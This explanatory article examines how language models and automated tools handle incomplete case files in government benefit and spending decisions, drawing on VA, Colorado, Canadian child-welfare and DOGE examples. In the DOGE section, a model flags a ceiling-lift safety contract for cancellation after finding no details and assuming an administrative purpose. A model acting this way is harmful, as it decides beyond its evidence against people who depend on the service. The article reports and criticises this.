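# Reliability of language models in government decisions when the records are incomplete

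## What it means to decide on an incomplete file

Public agencies decide a very large number of cases every year, such as whether an unemployed worker receives benefits or whether a charity may keep a grant. An official, called the adjudicator, finds the facts and applies a rule to them. Agencies have begun to give parts of this work to language models, but the files these models read are often incomplete, meaning that they lack at least one fact the rule requires. An agency decides prematurely if it rules on a case while a fact that could change the outcome is still unknown. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang et al., 2026) calls the tendency of AI systems to decide prematurely "presumptuousness".

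### What a language model does with a case

A language model is a computer program that takes in and produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns to predict how a text continues, one short piece at a time. The prompt is the text that a user or an agency's software gives the model. For a benefit claim, it might contain an instruction, the eligibility rule and the papers in the file. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. If a document is too long, the software may truncate it, so that the model receives only part of it.

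A model's own knowledge stops at the end of its training and may not include the regulation that governs a particular claim. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and adds the passages that best match the question to the prompt. Retrieval can supply the right rule but not a payslip that nobody has submitted. Afane and colleagues point out that a model may find the correct legal standard and still rule without enough facts to meet it.

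Agencies use models at different points in a case. A model may extract named facts, such as an amount or a date, from a document, or summarise the file for an official to read. It may also recommend an outcome, which an official can accept or reject, or issue the decision itself. In practice, recommending can come close to deciding, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking (automation bias). Even extraction and summaries can shape an outcome, since an official who reads only the summary will not notice a gap in the file that the summary doesn't mention.

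### The rule, the facts and four possible outcomes

An administrative decision starts from a rule listing the facts that must hold, and the agency needs evidence for each one. The adjudicator compares the evidence with the rule and can then grant the claim, deny it, ask for more information, or refer the case to someone else, such as a specialist or a senior colleague. A deferral means declining to decide yet and naming the missing fact. Research papers also call this abstention or an "inconclusive" answer.

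Suppose a city pays a winter heating allowance to tenants who live in the city, earn less than $2,000 a month and pay for their own heating. Ms Ortiz applies with a lease for a flat in the city and payslips that show $1,650 a month. The right outcome depends on what else the file contains about her heating.

| Evidence on who pays for the heating | Status of the fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A gas bill in her name | Established | Grant |
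| A landlord's letter stating that the rent includes heating | Absent | Deny |
| Nothing | Unknown | Ask her for a bill |
| Both the gas bill and the landlord's letter | In conflict | Ask both parties, or refer |

A fact is unknown if the record contains nothing about it, and absent if the record shows that it does not hold. If the city denies the claim in the third row because "the applicant does not pay for heating", it has treated an unknown fact as an absent one. Granting the claim would also be premature, and Ms Ortiz might have to pay the money back. Afane and colleagues describe both harms in unemployment insurance, where hasty denials leave workers who may qualify without benefits, and hasty approvals create overpayments that agencies later reclaim.

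A file can have blanks and still be complete enough to decide. The heating rule requires all three conditions, so the city can grant a claim only when all three are established, but it can deny one as soon as any condition is shown to be unmet. If the payslips had shown $2,600 a month, the city could have denied the claim at once, regardless of who paid for the heating. Requesting the gas bill would then have been a needless deferral. When a rule requires only one of two facts, establishing either is enough to grant the claim, and the other can stay unknown.

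Afane and colleagues put the test into a formula. Let F be the facts in a claim and R the requirements of the law. The information gap is then

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by F}

and a well-calibrated system should decide only when G is empty. Otherwise it should answer "inconclusive" and identify what is missing. The formula needs some care. Read literally, it would put the heating requirement into G even in the second row of the table, where the landlord's letter has settled the matter and nothing is missing. G has to contain only the requirements that the evidence leaves open, and a gap matters only if filling it could change the result.

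A system that always defers would never make a premature decision, but it would be useless because its coverage, the share of cases it decides, would be zero. A count of premature decisions therefore means little without a count of needless deferrals.

The legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s handled missing facts more simply. They encoded statutes as decision trees, with a separate node for each relevant fact, and stopped when a required fact was unavailable. They never scaled, because experts had to translate each provision by hand and the trees broke when statutes changed.

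Many legal conditions are also hard to answer with a plain yes or no. *Learning When Not to Decide* gives the example of a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in a place where the usual rate was $32 to $38. Under Colorado's rules, the outcome depends on whether the cut was "unreasonable" and whether the worker objected to it. To decide whether the cut was unreasonable, an adjudicator should consider, among other things, whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, and how the business was doing. The file has all the pay figures but mostly omits these circumstances, so the adjudicator must also judge whether enough is known to call the cut unreasonable.

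### Who has to fill the gap

The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact stays unproven, and the law assigns it differently from one programme to the next. In benefit claims it usually rests on the applicant, though not for every fact. In many US states, a worker who quit must show good cause for leaving, whereas an employer who dismissed a worker must show misconduct. If the file does not show why the job ended, the claim can therefore fail when the worker quit but succeed when the worker was dismissed.

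Some agencies must also gather evidence themselves. Under the "duty to assist", US federal law requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to make reasonable efforts to help claimants obtain the evidence their claims need. This includes private medical records and, when a decision requires one, a medical examination. If another federal agency holds the records, the department must keep requesting them until it receives them or is reasonably certain that they do not exist or that further efforts would be futile. The department does not have to help if there is no reasonable possibility that its help would substantiate the claim, and the claimant must still present and support the case. When the evidence for and against a claim is roughly balanced, the claimant gets the benefit of the doubt.

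German law goes further in principle. Under the duty of official investigation (*Untersuchungsgrundsatz*), found in both the Administrative Procedure Act and the Social Code, the authority must establish the facts on its own initiative and look for circumstances that favour the applicant as well as those that do not. The applicant has to cooperate. If a full investigation still leaves a fact unproven, the party who relies on it loses on that point.

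An agency may count a person's silence against them, but usually only after it has asked for the information. A German benefits authority can withhold a payment from an applicant whose failure to cooperate makes the investigation considerably harder, but it must first warn the applicant in writing and set a reasonable deadline. A missing record can also serve as evidence, but only if one would expect the record to exist. In *AZ v. Shinseki* (2013), a US federal appeals court held that the veterans' department could not treat the lack of a service record of an unreported sexual assault as evidence that the assault had not happened, because victims often do not report such assaults.

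The legal meaning of a blank field depends on whether the agency requested the fact, what it told the applicant about the consequences of not providing it, and how long it waited. A model that is given the application form but not the correspondence lacks this information. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt, older automated systems that used no language model, in effect left people to disprove findings that the agencies had drawn from incomplete data.

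### How often files have gaps

Adjudicators routinely work with incomplete files. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a US unemployment claim proceeds. The worker files a claim explaining how the job ended, the state agency notifies the employer, and the employer may dispute the account. If the two accounts differ, the adjudicator must go back to one or both parties, which can take weeks. Workers often do not know which facts matter legally, and employers may offer a conclusion ("misconduct") without the details behind it.

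The clearest measurement comes from a Colorado trial reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Eight of the state's adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with and without a language model that suggested topics and drafted follow-up questions. For each claim, they read the worker's application and any reply from the employer, then either prepared questions for one or both parties or indicated that the file already held enough for a decision. They chose to ask for more information in 87% of claims, and the rate was the same with and without the model. A typical questionnaire had about four questions.

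The 87% comes only from cases that began with the worker quitting, so it is not a rate for all unemployment claims. The reason for leaving is central in those cases, while an undisputed layoff may need little or no fact-finding. The researchers also stratified the sample, partly by whether the agency had sent follow-up questions at the time, so it may not mirror the caseload. The department chose the adjudicators, who were relatively experienced and had no backlog. The claims were historical, so their questions were never sent. An office under pressure might well ask less often. Even so, competent officials with time to think considered the first set of papers insufficient in most of these cases.

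The US Department of Labor expects states to investigate unemployment claims thoroughly but also to pay them quickly. It audits a sample of each state's decisions every quarter and, as Ho and colleagues explain, deducts points for inadequate fact-collection, misapplied law and poor written reasoning. A decision that scores below 95 out of 100 fails, and at least 75% of a state's decisions should pass. Between 2010 and 2019, states met that standard only 52% of the time. The department also expects states to make 87% of first payments within two or three weeks (this figure is unrelated to the Colorado one). Each request for more facts uses up some of that time, while the claimant waits without the money.

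### How widely governments use these models

The fullest official count of government AI uses comes from the United States, where most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total covers all kinds of AI, including predictive models and satellite software, not just language models. But text summarisation and chatbots are among the common uses, and 102 entries involve a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

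Reports differ on how much disclosed government AI use grew in 2025. GovExec gives 105%, measured against 1,757 uses in 2024. However, FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that the 2024 inventory eventually reached 2,133, which lowers the increase to about 69%. Part of that increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller disclosure rather than a major change in use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

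Most entries do not concern benefit decisions. Science was the most common category, followed by administration, information technology, law enforcement and health, although agencies often left the category blank. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or not yet deployed. About half of the Social Security Administration's listed uses (17) support service delivery and benefits processing.

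Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12.3%, as "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The label applies where AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, and that it is much easier to tell whether a system plays any part in the decision. With case files, an agency could reasonably conclude that a tool which summarises a claim for an adjudicator is not the principal basis of the ruling, even if the adjudicator reads little else.

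The inventory is also incomplete. It excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The White House budget office (OMB) compiles the list, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk unless the use is high-impact. An adjudicator's everyday chatbot may therefore have no entry of its own. The numbers also date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026 and had approved 139 by the time of FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Later federal documents may not mention AI by name. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead in most official communications.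 Because the inventory counts uses rather than cases, its total doesn't show how many claims involved a model.

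## How information is lost between the case file and the model

A language model decides from the text in its prompt, which is usually a reduced copy of the case file. Someone collects the papers, software finds them and turns them into text, and another program may condense them before the model or an official reads them. A fact can drop out at any step, so the model may receive an incomplete file even when the agency holds a complete one. The table shows seven such losses in Ms Ortiz's claim for the heating allowance.

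| Stage | What happens to her claim | Could the model notice? | Could a reviewer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Nobody asks for her gas bill | Yes, if the prompt contains the rule | Yes, by checking the file against the rule |
| Retrieval | The bill is in the store, but the search does not return it | It may notice the gap, but not that the bill exists | Yes, with a list of everything in the file |
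| Truncation | The software cuts the lease before the clause on heating | Sometimes, from a broken sentence or a page number | Yes, by opening the original |
| Scanning | Her income of $1,650 becomes $7,650 | Only if another document gives a different figure | Yes, by looking at the scanned page |
| Summary | The summary covers her income and address but omits the bill | It may notice the gap, but not that the bill exists | Only by going back to the file |
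| Outdated version | The model reads a lease that the landlord has since replaced | Only if dates or other papers reveal it | Yes, if the newer lease is in the file |
| Conflict | The summary mentions the bill but not the landlord's letter that contradicts it | Only while it has both documents | Only by reading both documents |

People notice missing information most easily when something else shows that it should be there. If a rule requires proof of heating costs, they can tell that a bill is missing, and if the last page is marked "3 of 12", they can tell that nine pages are missing. A well-written summary usually gives no sign that anything was left out.

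### Evidence that nobody collected

80% of the 600,000 claims pending at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) were at the evidence-gathering stage, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The VA has automated part of this work since December 2021 with a tool called Automated Decision Support. The fullest account of the tool's effects is Hogan's (2026) *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, an investigation for The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The broadcaster KSL also published it.

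The tool covers only certain medical conditions. When a veteran files a claim for one of them, the tool collects medical records from the VA and from the veteran's time in service, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. If it finds the evidence insufficient, it orders a medical examination. Otherwise the claim goes to a human rater, who refers to the summary when deciding how severe the condition is, how far military service caused it and how much to pay. According to FedScoop, a VA official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

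KSL does not say whether any part of the tool is a language model. Keyword scanning is much older than language models, and software can fill a summary template with extracted values without generating new text, although a language model could do both jobs. The tool's record is therefore evidence about automated evidence-gathering and should not be counted for or against language models.

The check for sufficient evidence can fail in two ways. If the tool sends a claim forward without an examination that the veteran needed, the VA has breached its duty to assist. If it orders an unnecessary examination, the claim is deferred and the veteran waits longer. Appeal statistics can show the breaches, but probably not the unnecessary examinations.

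The VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021, just before it introduced the tool. The number rose every year and passed 329,000 in fiscal 2026. These totals include only errors found because a veteran appealed, and they don't separate the tool's mistakes from the staff's. Over the same period, the VA expanded the tool to offices across the country. In its budget documents, the VA credits the tool with nearly 300,000 decisions in 2023, presumably meaning decisions the tool helped prepare. By April 2026 the pace had reached 50,000 a month, and the VA plans to use the tool on 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

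The VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told The Beam there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the rise to the number of denials that veterans took to higher-level review, in which a more senior reviewer reexamines the decision. That number quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

His explanation could account for much of the increase. If reviews had quadrupled and errors had surfaced at the 2021 rate, the count would have risen from 66,000 to about 264,000, which is about three-quarters of the actual rise to 329,000. This is a rough estimate, because Slaven's comparison starts a year before the error count does, and errors can also surface in other appeals. Growth in claims also raises the count, since more decisions bring more denials and more reviews. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* describes record output and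 a 66% drop in the backlog between January 2025 and March 2026.

Higher-level reviewers sent back about 23% of decisions in fiscal 2021 and 35% in fiscal 2026. A larger caseload does not by itself explain why the error rate rose, and Slaven did not address the figures when The Beam presented them to him. The increase does not show that the tool is responsible either, because reviewers also send decisions back when they disagree with them, and the mix of veterans who appeal may have changed. The mix of claims may have changed too, because the PACT Act, a 2022 law, extended benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances.

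Because the tool expanded gradually, analysts could run a better test by comparing error rates for each medical condition before and after the tool began to cover it, and with rates for conditions it did not yet cover. The published totals do not allow this comparison, so they show only that errors and automation increased together.

Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that errors were falling. She cited a measure that scores each condition in a sample of approvals and denials. It put accuracy over twelve months at close to 94%, below the target of 96%. Her claim and the appeal figures can both be right, because her sample also covers decisions that nobody appealed.

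In 2025 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, reviewed VA regional offices in Chicago, San Juan and Louisville, where employees said that the tool often missed details and failed to extract critical evidence. According to the San Juan report, claims often went forward only partly developed. At the hearing that FedScoop covered, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the VA's automation and AI tools often produced incorrect information, and that examiners had come to feel like unpaid software testers.

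Two rulings by the Board of Veterans' Appeals are examples. In a 2024 case, the VA had proposed cutting a veteran's compensation for hearing loss, but a review found that an automated system had failed to identify relevant evidence in the record. In a 2025 case, the VA had denied a claim for asthma without providing an asthma examination. The judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's treatment records, and sent the claim back. A person comparing the summary with the original records could see what was missing, but this comparison was made only after the veteran appealed.

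Fox News reported on an earlier review by the VA's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, of 60 high blood pressure claims that had gone through a system the VA introduced in December 2021, apparently the same tool. More than a quarter ended in a wrong decision. That rate is high, but the sample was small and covered a single condition, and judging the system's effect would require a comparison with similar claims that staff had handled alone.

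Under Medicare's WISeR programme, private companies have used AI since January 2026 to help review requests for advance approval of certain treatments in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained records about the programme through a lawsuit. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters among them in which the government complained that the companies had left decision letters blank or incomplete, or had never sent them. The documents that EFF describes show long delays and thousands of denials, but they do not show that gaps in patients' files caused either.

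### Documents that the search does not return

Retrieval software usually divides documents into short passages and represents each one as a list of numbers. It compares these with the numbers for the question and gives the model the closest matches, up to a set limit. The software can leave out a very important passage because it does not resemble the question closely enough, and the passages the model receives do not show whether the next closest match would have changed the answer.

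*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related failure at a large Canadian child welfare agency. Its caseworkers draw up a service plan with each family that lists activities such as learning to control anger. They record every visit, call and email in case notes, which average 73 per family. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it too long, and wanted to know whether a model could use the notes to track their progress.

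The researchers tested Llama 3.1, a language model small enough to run on local machines, which kept the records private. For each of 6,031 notes from 100 families, they prompted the model to write a summary and then answer yes or no on whether the summary indicated progress on a planned activity. One researcher labelled all the notes by hand and consulted two colleagues from the agency about the ambiguous ones.

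| Length of the case | Relevant notes missed | Irrelevant notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 13.5% | 26.5% |
| 146–232 days | 13.5% | 32.4% |
| 233–387 days | 14.6% | 47.0% |
| 388–840 days | 13.4% | 38.2% |

Families in the third row had about 59 notes each. If half of those were relevant, the model would have flagged about 39 notes, 14 of them wrongly, and missed four relevant ones. A caseworker could discard the 14 after reading them, but would have no reason to look for the four it missed.

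The model often missed notes because it could not connect an acronym or the name of a local service with an activity. In one example, it missed a note relevant to an activity about mental health and substance use. The note gave a hospital's initials and said that staff had put the client on a "Form 1", a term used in mental health care. Some of the model's wrong flags came from phrases with a specific meaning in social work. If an activity mentioned a family's "support system", the model tended to flag any note about support.

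Moon and colleagues were not trying to build a finished product, and a larger model would probably recognise more of the abbreviations. But some disagreements had no clear answer. One plan called for a mediator to help two separated parents agree on custody and access, but the caseworker reluctantly took on that role. The agency's own staff could see reasons both for and against counting the notes about this as progress. The study also measured relevance to a family's plan, which differs from finding a fact that would change a legal decision.

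### Text that the software cuts off or misreads

Truncation usually happens in the software that prepares the prompt. This software may pass on only the opening of each document, as happened when the VA used a model to review its contracts in 2025. The model may notice the cut if the text stops mid-sentence, but many cuts fall where a document could plausibly end. The software can count how much it removed, so developers could easily add a warning to the prompt and to the record that a reviewer reads.

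A scanned page is a picture until software converts it into characters. The software may misread a smudged number or a handwritten date, and the error then looks just like correct text. Some programs attach a confidence score to each reading, but the score helps only if the next step in the process uses it.

A system can also read a document correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The VA pays a monthly benefit, called Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, to the families of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. In May 2020 it began to automate some of these claims. The system extracts data from scanned documents, such as death certificates and application forms, then decides claims using fixed rules that VA staff wrote, not a language model. When a claim meets every rule, the system can approve it, authorise payment and write to the family without human involvement.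 It passes all other claims to staff, so it never refuses a claim itself.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) checked a sample of 160 of the about 8,100 approvals made from September 2023 to August 2024. Half of the sample involved high blood pressure, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in those cases. Nine of the 160 approvals led to a wrong payment. From these, the auditors estimated 418 wrong payments in total, worth $6.7 million. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the report gives cautious minimums of about 190 decisions and $2.7 million.

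The Inspector General's total of $2.7 million includes underpayments as well as overpayments. In some cases the VA system failed to pay a surviving spouse an extra amount for a caregiver, and in others it set the wrong start date or did not verify that the claimant was eligible. News coverage treated the total as money wrongly approved, and *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes it as overpayments for deaths that the system had wrongly linked to military service.

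Nieberg describes one family who received approval for $22,692 within two days. The claim depended on a connection between hypertension and pulmonary hypertension, which are different conditions. The Inspector General found that the VA would have needed a medical opinion to link them. The system approved the claim without one, so the decision in the claimant's favour was premature. An official familiar with the two conditions could have spotted the gap, but the rules didn't include a check for it, so the system would make the same error in every similar claim.

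The same review found a far more common problem in the decision records. At least 8,000 decisions or letters did not list the evidence properly. Most decisions mentioned only the death certificate, and often left out the documents the system had used to confirm that the claimant was the veteran's surviving spouse. At least 7,000 letters also omitted findings in the claimant's favour, which are normally binding on later decision-makers. A family that needs such a finding for a later claim may not know it exists.

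The VA Office of Inspector General found that the available evidence supported most of the approvals of survivors' benefits claims, so the headline of WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) is too strong. The main loss was in how the decisions were explained. A reader of a decision that lists only a death certificate cannot tell whether the system checked the marriage or never had proof of it.

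A VA analyst had reported the incomplete lists in April 2020, but the department closed the report that month without taking action. Its quality checks for automated claims did not cover the lists. Another 20 decisions from September and October 2025 contained similar errors. The technology modernisation plan that the VA had submitted to Congress did not disclose that the system approved some claims without human involvement.

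The VA maintains that its automated decisions meet all legal requirements, but it agreed to improve the letters. It planned an update by the end of October 2026 to add the dates it received evidence. The VA Office of Inspector General accepted the revised quality checklist in July 2026 but kept open its recommendation to strengthen the automation.

### Facts that the summary leaves out

A summary can be wrong because it contains a false statement or omits a true one. A reviewer can check a suspicious statement by looking up the passage it came from. Finding an omission is harder because the reviewer may have to read the whole file, which is the work the agency introduced the summary to avoid.

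In the Canadian study, the model summarised each note and then answered the question about each activity from that summary. The researchers set no limit on the summary's length so that detailed notes would keep more of their content. The model still missed about one relevant note in seven. The results do not show how often the summary dropped the relevant facts and how often it kept them but the model failed to recognise them.

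To measure omissions directly, an evaluator needs a list of the facts that matter for the decision. For a care assessment, these might include a recent fall or the loss of a family carer, and for an asylum claim, the date of an arrest or a threat against a relative. The evaluator then checks which of these facts appear in the original papers and which of those also appear in the summary. Counting them all equally could be misleading, because a summary might include nine routine details but omit the one the claim depends on.

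The model that writes a summary has the full text, so it can in principle check its draft against a list of the facts a rule requires. A second model that receives only the summary may notice that a required fact is missing if its prompt includes the rule, but it cannot tell whether the file lacks that fact or the summary omitted it. The agency might then ask an applicant for a document they have already sent.

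### Outdated versions and conflicting accounts

A document in the case file can be out of date. The child welfare agency formally reviews each service plan every six months, but a family's circumstances can change much faster. Moon and colleagues describe a plan that called for better communication between family members. If a parent were then placed under house arrest and could not visit the child, later notes would no longer concern the planned activity. In the longest cases, the share of notes that matched the plan fell in the second half as new problems emerged. A model that measured progress against the old plan would show little activity while the caseworker was dealing with an emergency.

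Rules also change. Until March 2025, the VA's manual required staff to explain survivor decisions in a long narrative. The VA removed that requirement the same month the Inspector General presented the preliminary findings. A model that checked a 2024 decision against the current manual would apply the wrong standard. It could detect the mismatch only if the manual were dated and the prompt included the decision date. Reviewers have the same difficulty unless the agency keeps earlier versions.

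When documents conflict, a summary may settle a disagreement that the adjudicator ought to resolve. In Ms Ortiz's case, the sentence "the applicant pays for her own heating, as her gas bill shows" would report the bill correctly but omit the conflicting letter from her landlord. A model that has both documents can point out the conflict, especially if it is prompted to look for one. If an earlier step has already merged them into one account, the model that reads that account has no separate documents to compare.

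Veterans get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against their claim is balanced, so losing the evidence on one side can decide the case. A rater who reads only the unfavourable half will not know that the evidence was balanced. Under the VA's manual, staff should explain how they weighed the evidence, including when they decided in the claimant's favour because both sides were equally persuasive. The Inspector General found that the automated system for survivor claims could not identify which decisions needed this fuller explanation.

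Steps that protect privacy can also make it harder to tell which person a note describes. Before the Canadian study began, the researchers replaced people's names in the notes with general labels. If a plan required a particular parent to do something, the model accepted any note showing that someone had done it. The human reader could usually tell from pronouns and context which parent the note was about.

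## Two spending reviews that judged contracts and grants from fragments

In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new office under the US president, used language models to help choose contracts and grants to cancel. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), they gave a model the opening pages of contracts. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives, they gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants. The agencies held the full contracts and applications, so the files were incomplete only because DOGE staff left out the rest. An executive order of 26 February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to finish reviewing their contracts and grants, so time was short in both reviews.

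### How the contract script worked

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote the script for the VA. ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained the code and prompts, interviewed him and asked outside experts to examine his work. Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience in software but none in health care or government, and no formal training in AI. He started on 17 March and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write the code. The VA said it had 76,000 contracts (Lavingia said 90,000), and he said nobody could review that many by hand in the time allowed.

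The script handled each contract in three steps:

1. It cut the text after the first 10,000 characters. ProPublica equates this with about 2,500 words, although 1,700 would be closer for ordinary English.
2. It sent the shortened text to a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and asked for the contract number, the total value and other key details.
3. It sent the same opening pages again, this time with instructions on which contracts to cancel. The model replied whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel, and gave a reason.

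Lavingia then gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

Other OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had already signed a contract for. Even with that model, the script could have sent a long contract in several parts and combined the answers.

In response to the first request, the model made its most conspicuous errors when it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the model had overstated them almost a thousandfold. ProPublica calls these values hallucinations, meaning that the model made them up, but it also found that some wrong amounts arose because the script supplied an outdated version of a contract or the model picked up an irrelevant number from the page. A thousand unrelated misreadings are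 unlikely to produce the same figure, so the $34 million errors probably had a common source. Counting how often each value appeared would have exposed them.

Public databases such as USASpending already held the correct values, so the model did not need to supply them. Waldo Jaquith, an Obama appointee who had overseen IT contracting at the Treasury Department, said DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

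The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. Lavingia had told it to cancel anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and nearly every justification used some form of that phrase. About a third included the claim that the VA could do the work itself. The prompts contained no information about how the VA operates, which contracts it could not do without or which ones federal law required. They also left out the department's hiring freeze and officials' goal of cutting about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff.

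Some of the recommendations had little to do with missing facts. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It described another contract as essential for accurate medical records and billing, then flagged it anyway as a "soft service". The model had identified what these contracts were for, but it applied a rule that left out most of the services a hospital needs to run.

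### A contract with every field blank

One of the flagged contracts paid for maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. Staff use the lifts to reposition patients, and the contract described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model returned "not found" for every key contract detail the script requested, but still classed the contract as "munchable".

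The justification, which ProPublica published, cites a lack of "evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and then reaches its conclusion by "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The model treated missing information about clinical use as a sign that there was none, and then assumed a purpose that the record did not give. The same rule would have spared the contract if the model had assumed it was for medical equipment, and the blank fields gave no reason to prefer one assumption over the other.

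The right response was to defer and ask for the rest of the contract. This would have taken little effort because the VA already had the document, whereas a benefit claimant may need weeks to find a missing one. The blank fields also made it obvious that information was missing, and a few lines of code could have stopped the script from requesting a recommendation.

Lavingia's rule made the gap more harmful because it told the model to cancel any contract that did not directly support patient care. A contract therefore needed evidence of that support in the pages the model saw to avoid being flagged. The prompt also told the model to cancel contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but the model could flag a contract on that ground only if it saw evidence of a link to DEI. It flagged very few, and procurement experts told ProPublica that such information was very unlikely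 to appear in the first few pages. Leaving out the later pages therefore hid reasons to cancel contracts as well as reasons to keep them.

### Faults of input, instruction and model

The errors in the VA review had different causes, and a better model would have prevented only some of them.

| Error | Where the fault lay | Could a better model have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model never received the later pages | Input: the script cut the text | No, but it could have pointed out the cut |
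| It reported a value from an outdated contract | Input: the script supplied the wrong version | Only if the text mentioned a later one |
| It reported an irrelevant number as the value | Model | Probably |
| It flagged internet service | Instruction: the rule spared only direct patient care | Perhaps, by questioning the rule |
| It had to judge whether prices were reasonable | Instruction and input: the prompt gave no guide to normal prices | No, but it could have declined to judge |
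| It flagged the ceiling-lift contract | All three: the cut, the rule and the model's own assumption | Yes, by deferring |

The prompts also put the same general instructions before both requests, so a model that only had to copy out a contract number was also given instructions about munchable status, soft services and DEI. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

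When Lavingia clarified the prompt to correct past mistakes, he addressed only contracts that the model had failed to flag. He thought he had probably made these corrections after someone at DOGE complained that the script was "not being aggressive enough". If a developer fixes missed cancellations without also counting wrongful ones, the wrongful ones are likely to increase.

Some experts objected to the whole idea. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that deciding which jobs the VA could do in-house required a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staffing, which the model lacked. A newer model reading whole contracts would probably extract the values better, so his criticism would apply less to it. But no contract records whether a particular hospital has staff to spare, so someone would still have to supply that information. Someone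 would also have to run the same prompts and model on the full texts to find out how many of the 2,000 flags came from truncating the texts alone.

### What the VA did with the list

Lavingia admitted that his script had made mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said he had always known that others would vet the list, and that the VA did not end any contract "without human review".

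The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent". He said the department cancelled or reduced contracts only after several reviews by its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. He also said it would not end work that served veterans or that it could not do itself unless it had a contingency plan.

Outsiders could not easily check how thorough these reviews were. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, staff sometimes had very little time to defend a contract DOGE had picked out, in one case a few hours. An internal email limited their justification to one sentence of at most 255 characters. These accounts come from before Lavingia's arrival, so they may not describe how staff vetted his list.

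By June 2025, VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. ProPublica matched at least two dozen cancelled contracts to the DOGE list, or little more than 1% of those the script had flagged. The matched contracts included one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments, one for blood sample analysis in a VA research project, and one for tools to measure and improve nursing care.

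The true number may be much higher, because the VA had not given details of its cancellations even to the members of Congress who asked for them. A match does not prove that the script caused the cancellation, since officials could have picked the same contract for their own reasons. There may be few matches because VA staff rejected most of the flags, as the department's account suggests, or only because reporters could not see the other cancellations.

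### One question about each humanities grant

The NEH review left a much fuller record because the grantees sued. McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the ruling by a federal judge in New York, draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Normally, panels of experts assess each application, NEH staff make a recommendation, a national council reviews it and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about two decades, could recall it terminating only a couple of grants, because the recipients had not complied with the terms.

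In early 2025, NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "N/A" (not applicable) according to how closely they related to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, the DOGE officials assigned to the agency, had no experience of administering grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already made his own list, with headings such as "Craziest Grants", using a keyword search of the grant descriptions for words including "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He then used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI among the grants that NEH staff had marked N/A.

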